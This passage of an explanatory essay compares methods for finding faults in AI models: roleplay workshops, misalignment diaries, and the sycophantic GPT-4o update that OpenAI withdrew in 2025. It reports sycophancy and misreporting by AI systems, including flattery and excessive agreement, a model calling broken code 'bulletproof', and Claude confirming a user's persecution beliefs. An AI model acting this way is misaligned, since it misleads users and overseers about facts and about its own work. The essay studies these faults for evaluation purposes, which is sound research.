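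The developers already wanted an assistant that is truthful, remembers what people say and makes sense, and they needed to know whether this particular system would be like that. A group could foresee all 32 types in a loose sense by asking for those qualities, but the developers couldn't learn from such a request whether the system would have them.

Researchers could use the list for a fairer test. They could ask jobseekers and careers advisers who haven't seen it to roleplay the same service and write down the faults they expect, then compare those predictions with the 32 types. The researchers would also have to count the predictions that match nothing in the logs, because a group that predicts every possible fault doesn't help developers decide what to fix.

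### Diaries that led to design ideas

For *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues recruited 12 researchers who used language models as research assistants. The participants came from the team's own academic networks and worked in fields from machine learning to the humanities. For two weeks before a workshop, they kept a "misalignment diary" of moments when they noticed that a reply didn't fit the situation. They wrote down what they had asked for and why, what was wrong with the reply, what they did about it, and how it ended.

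Some entries described failures at a task, such as invented authors, incorrect quotations and muddled figures. Others described answers that were too narrow or ethically doubtful. One participant asked broadly for publications on antislavery movements and got mostly American material. When another asked how to handle distress among people taking part in a study, the model suggested that excluding people in a mental health crisis would not fit the study's focus on lived experience. A third group of entries concerned the conversation itself. ChatGPT called its corrections to one participant's code "bulletproof", although they didn't work, and another participant spent longer writing requests for a drawing than it would have taken to draw it. A few people reported no misalignment.

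Participants then met in four workshops of about three hours, in groups of three from similar fields. Each person presented two diary entries, and the group discussed what had happened, why it mattered and which values were at risk. The group chose one kind of misalignment to work on and turned it into a goal. Participants picked images as metaphors for what a user might do about the problem, then sketched tools or interface features.

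Several ideas can be traced to particular episodes. The participant who had received the advice about distress belonged to a group that wanted to work "carefully and responsibly" with vulnerable people. They compared using a model to herding goats, because a few answers may wander off without warning, and sketched an interface that would show the assumptions behind an answer. The participant with the faulty code had made some progress on another task by opening a new session, and proposed a way to restart or rewind a conversation. The participant who had wasted time on the drawing proposed a guide to when the model was likely to be useful.

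These links are useful because each feature comes with a case to test it on. A developer can ask the model about distress again and see whether disclosing its assumptions would have warned the researcher. However, Arzberger and colleagues had no comparison group that worked without diaries, so they can't show how much the real episodes changed the designs. For example, someone who had never kept a diary might also ask for a rewind button. Participants often struggled to get from an episode to a value and then to a feature, and many of their proposals stayed abstract.

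Some participants also treated not using the model as a legitimate response to misalignment. This option is easy to miss in a roleplay because the person playing the user has come to have a conversation and leaving would end the scene, whereas real users can leave at any time.

Diaries have a serious gap of their own, since people can't record a mistake they believe, as the tenant might believe an invented deadline.

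Organisers could combine the two methods by putting real replies from diaries into a script. The person playing the assistant would read out the actual advice about distress, and someone who had taken part in that kind of research could respond. The group would then judge a fault that none of its members would have invented.

### The GPT-4o update

Human testers and measurements disagreed about an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it the following Monday. The model had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

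Before the release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations of abilities such as maths and coding, and of the model's personality and general usefulness. Its safety evaluations focused on harm by malicious users, but also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. In a small user trial, the company recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use. The automated evaluations generally looked good and the trial users seemed to like the new version. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy.

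Experienced model designers also spent considerable time talking to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says they were more worried about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on these impressions. It released the update because trial users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

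*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times report syndicated in Khaleej Times, includes employees' accounts of a clearer warning. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had found that the version felt off, that it was too eager to prolong conversations, and that it validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy. The accounts may be compatible if staff discussed the problem without recording it as a formal test result. But if the team had already identified the fault, the decision is harder to excuse on the grounds that the warning was only a vague feeling.

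In its early explanation, OpenAI said it believed that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. One of the changes rewarded the model during training for replies that got a thumbs-up from users. No one had written the flattering replies in advance, so a roleplay group would have had no script to find them in.

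### What the case implies for human judgement

The testers' reaction is good evidence that people can notice a fault in conversation that a company's measurements miss. It also shows that noticing a fault helps little if whoever decides on the release can dismiss the objection. OpenAI promised to let testers' impressions block a launch even when the metrics are good, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to add evaluations for sycophancy.

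But the trial users were human judges too, and they liked the update. They were getting answers to their own questions, and OpenAI mostly learned whether they approved of a reply or came back for more. The testers, by contrast, were comparing the model's behaviour with the company's written principles. Workshop organisers who ask "Which assistant did you prefer?" will measure roughly what the trial did. Asking "Did the assistant agree with anything it should have questioned?" gives participants a reason to criticise a reply they enjoyed.

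Comparing a model with an older version can also hide a fault that both share. The Decoder, summarising the Times report, says that the version OpenAI restored also had problems with sycophancy. Testers who were used to that version may have noticed only the increase in sycophancy. IDEO's method of comparing two scripts can likewise miss a fault that appears in both.

The case provides much less support for roleplaying before a model exists. The testers were talking to the real model and objected to what it said. OpenAI had also foreseen the risk. Its principles already discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the problem for some time. A workshop could have produced the same principle, and the update could still have gone out, because the company had no test for the principle and no rule about what to do if the model failed.

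A single failure also isn't enough to tell how reliable such testers are. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If testers had felt that something was off each time, their unease about this one would have been a poor guide, and OpenAI didn't report in its accounts how often testers had objected before. A team could measure its testers' reliability by recording every objection before a launch and checking later which ones were justified.

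Discussion prompts might have made the testers' unease more useful. The council's group asked at which line Dana's answers became shorter or colder. If each tester had marked the reply where a conversation began to feel wrong, several might have picked the same kind of reply. Engineers could have turned those replies into a test for excessive agreement, and managers would have had more specific evidence than a feeling to weigh against the trial results.

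Expert judgement can also improve a model directly. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and, by its own measurement, reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%.

### Faults that appear with long use, scale or tools

OpenAI admitted in its first account of the withdrawal that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) studied one such change. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges asked a chatbot whatever they normally would, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, with and without information from those conversations, and used a language model to judge whether the advice was too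 agreeable.

A stored profile of the user increased excessive agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini, but produced no significant change in GPT 5.1. A roleplay would not show how any of these models would respond to such a profile, even if organisers gave the person playing the assistant two weeks of notes about the user.

How a system stores memories can also matter. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) describes tests using generated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception. It reports that models with memory systems were more sycophantic than models simply given the chat history, and that extracting what to remember substantially increased the sycophancy. Suppose a claimant wrongly tells the council's assistant that students can never get housing benefit, and the assistant corrects her. If the memory system keeps her statement but drops the correction, the next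 conversation may start from her mistake, and a group acting out one conversation at a time would not see this.

Safeguards can also weaken over a long conversation. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its protections worked in short exchanges but could become less reliable in long ones. OpenAI was still working on the problem the following year, when its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced changes for cases where signs of risk emerge gradually.

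Other faults are so rare that they show up only in very large samples of conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used privacy-preserving software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where both lead authors worked. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or lead users to hand over moral judgements or act against their own values. They mostly measured this potential rather than actual harm. The most common severe form, a risk of distorted beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

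At that rate, 20 ordinary conversations would have at most a 2% chance of including a severe case. Workshop groups can choose their scenes, though, and could write one about a man who is convinced that his neighbours are persecuting him. A nurse in the group could help work out what the assistant ought to say. But a person playing the assistant would be unlikely to answer "CONFIRMED", as the logs show the real assistant did in some conversations of this kind.

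In another pattern, Claude wrote complete personal messages for users to send. Some users regretted sending them, saying things like "it wasn't me". A group could foresee this regret by acting out a second scene, set after the message has arrived. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for these harms received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline, so users' approval at the time was a poor guide to whether the conversation was good for them, as it was with GPT-4o.

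Two people roleplaying a conversation would not reproduce some incidents from 2026, which came from AI agents acting on outside computer systems. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that even its own evaluations had missed unwanted behaviour by a model designed to work alone for long periods. The company discovered the behaviour only during limited, monitored internal use.
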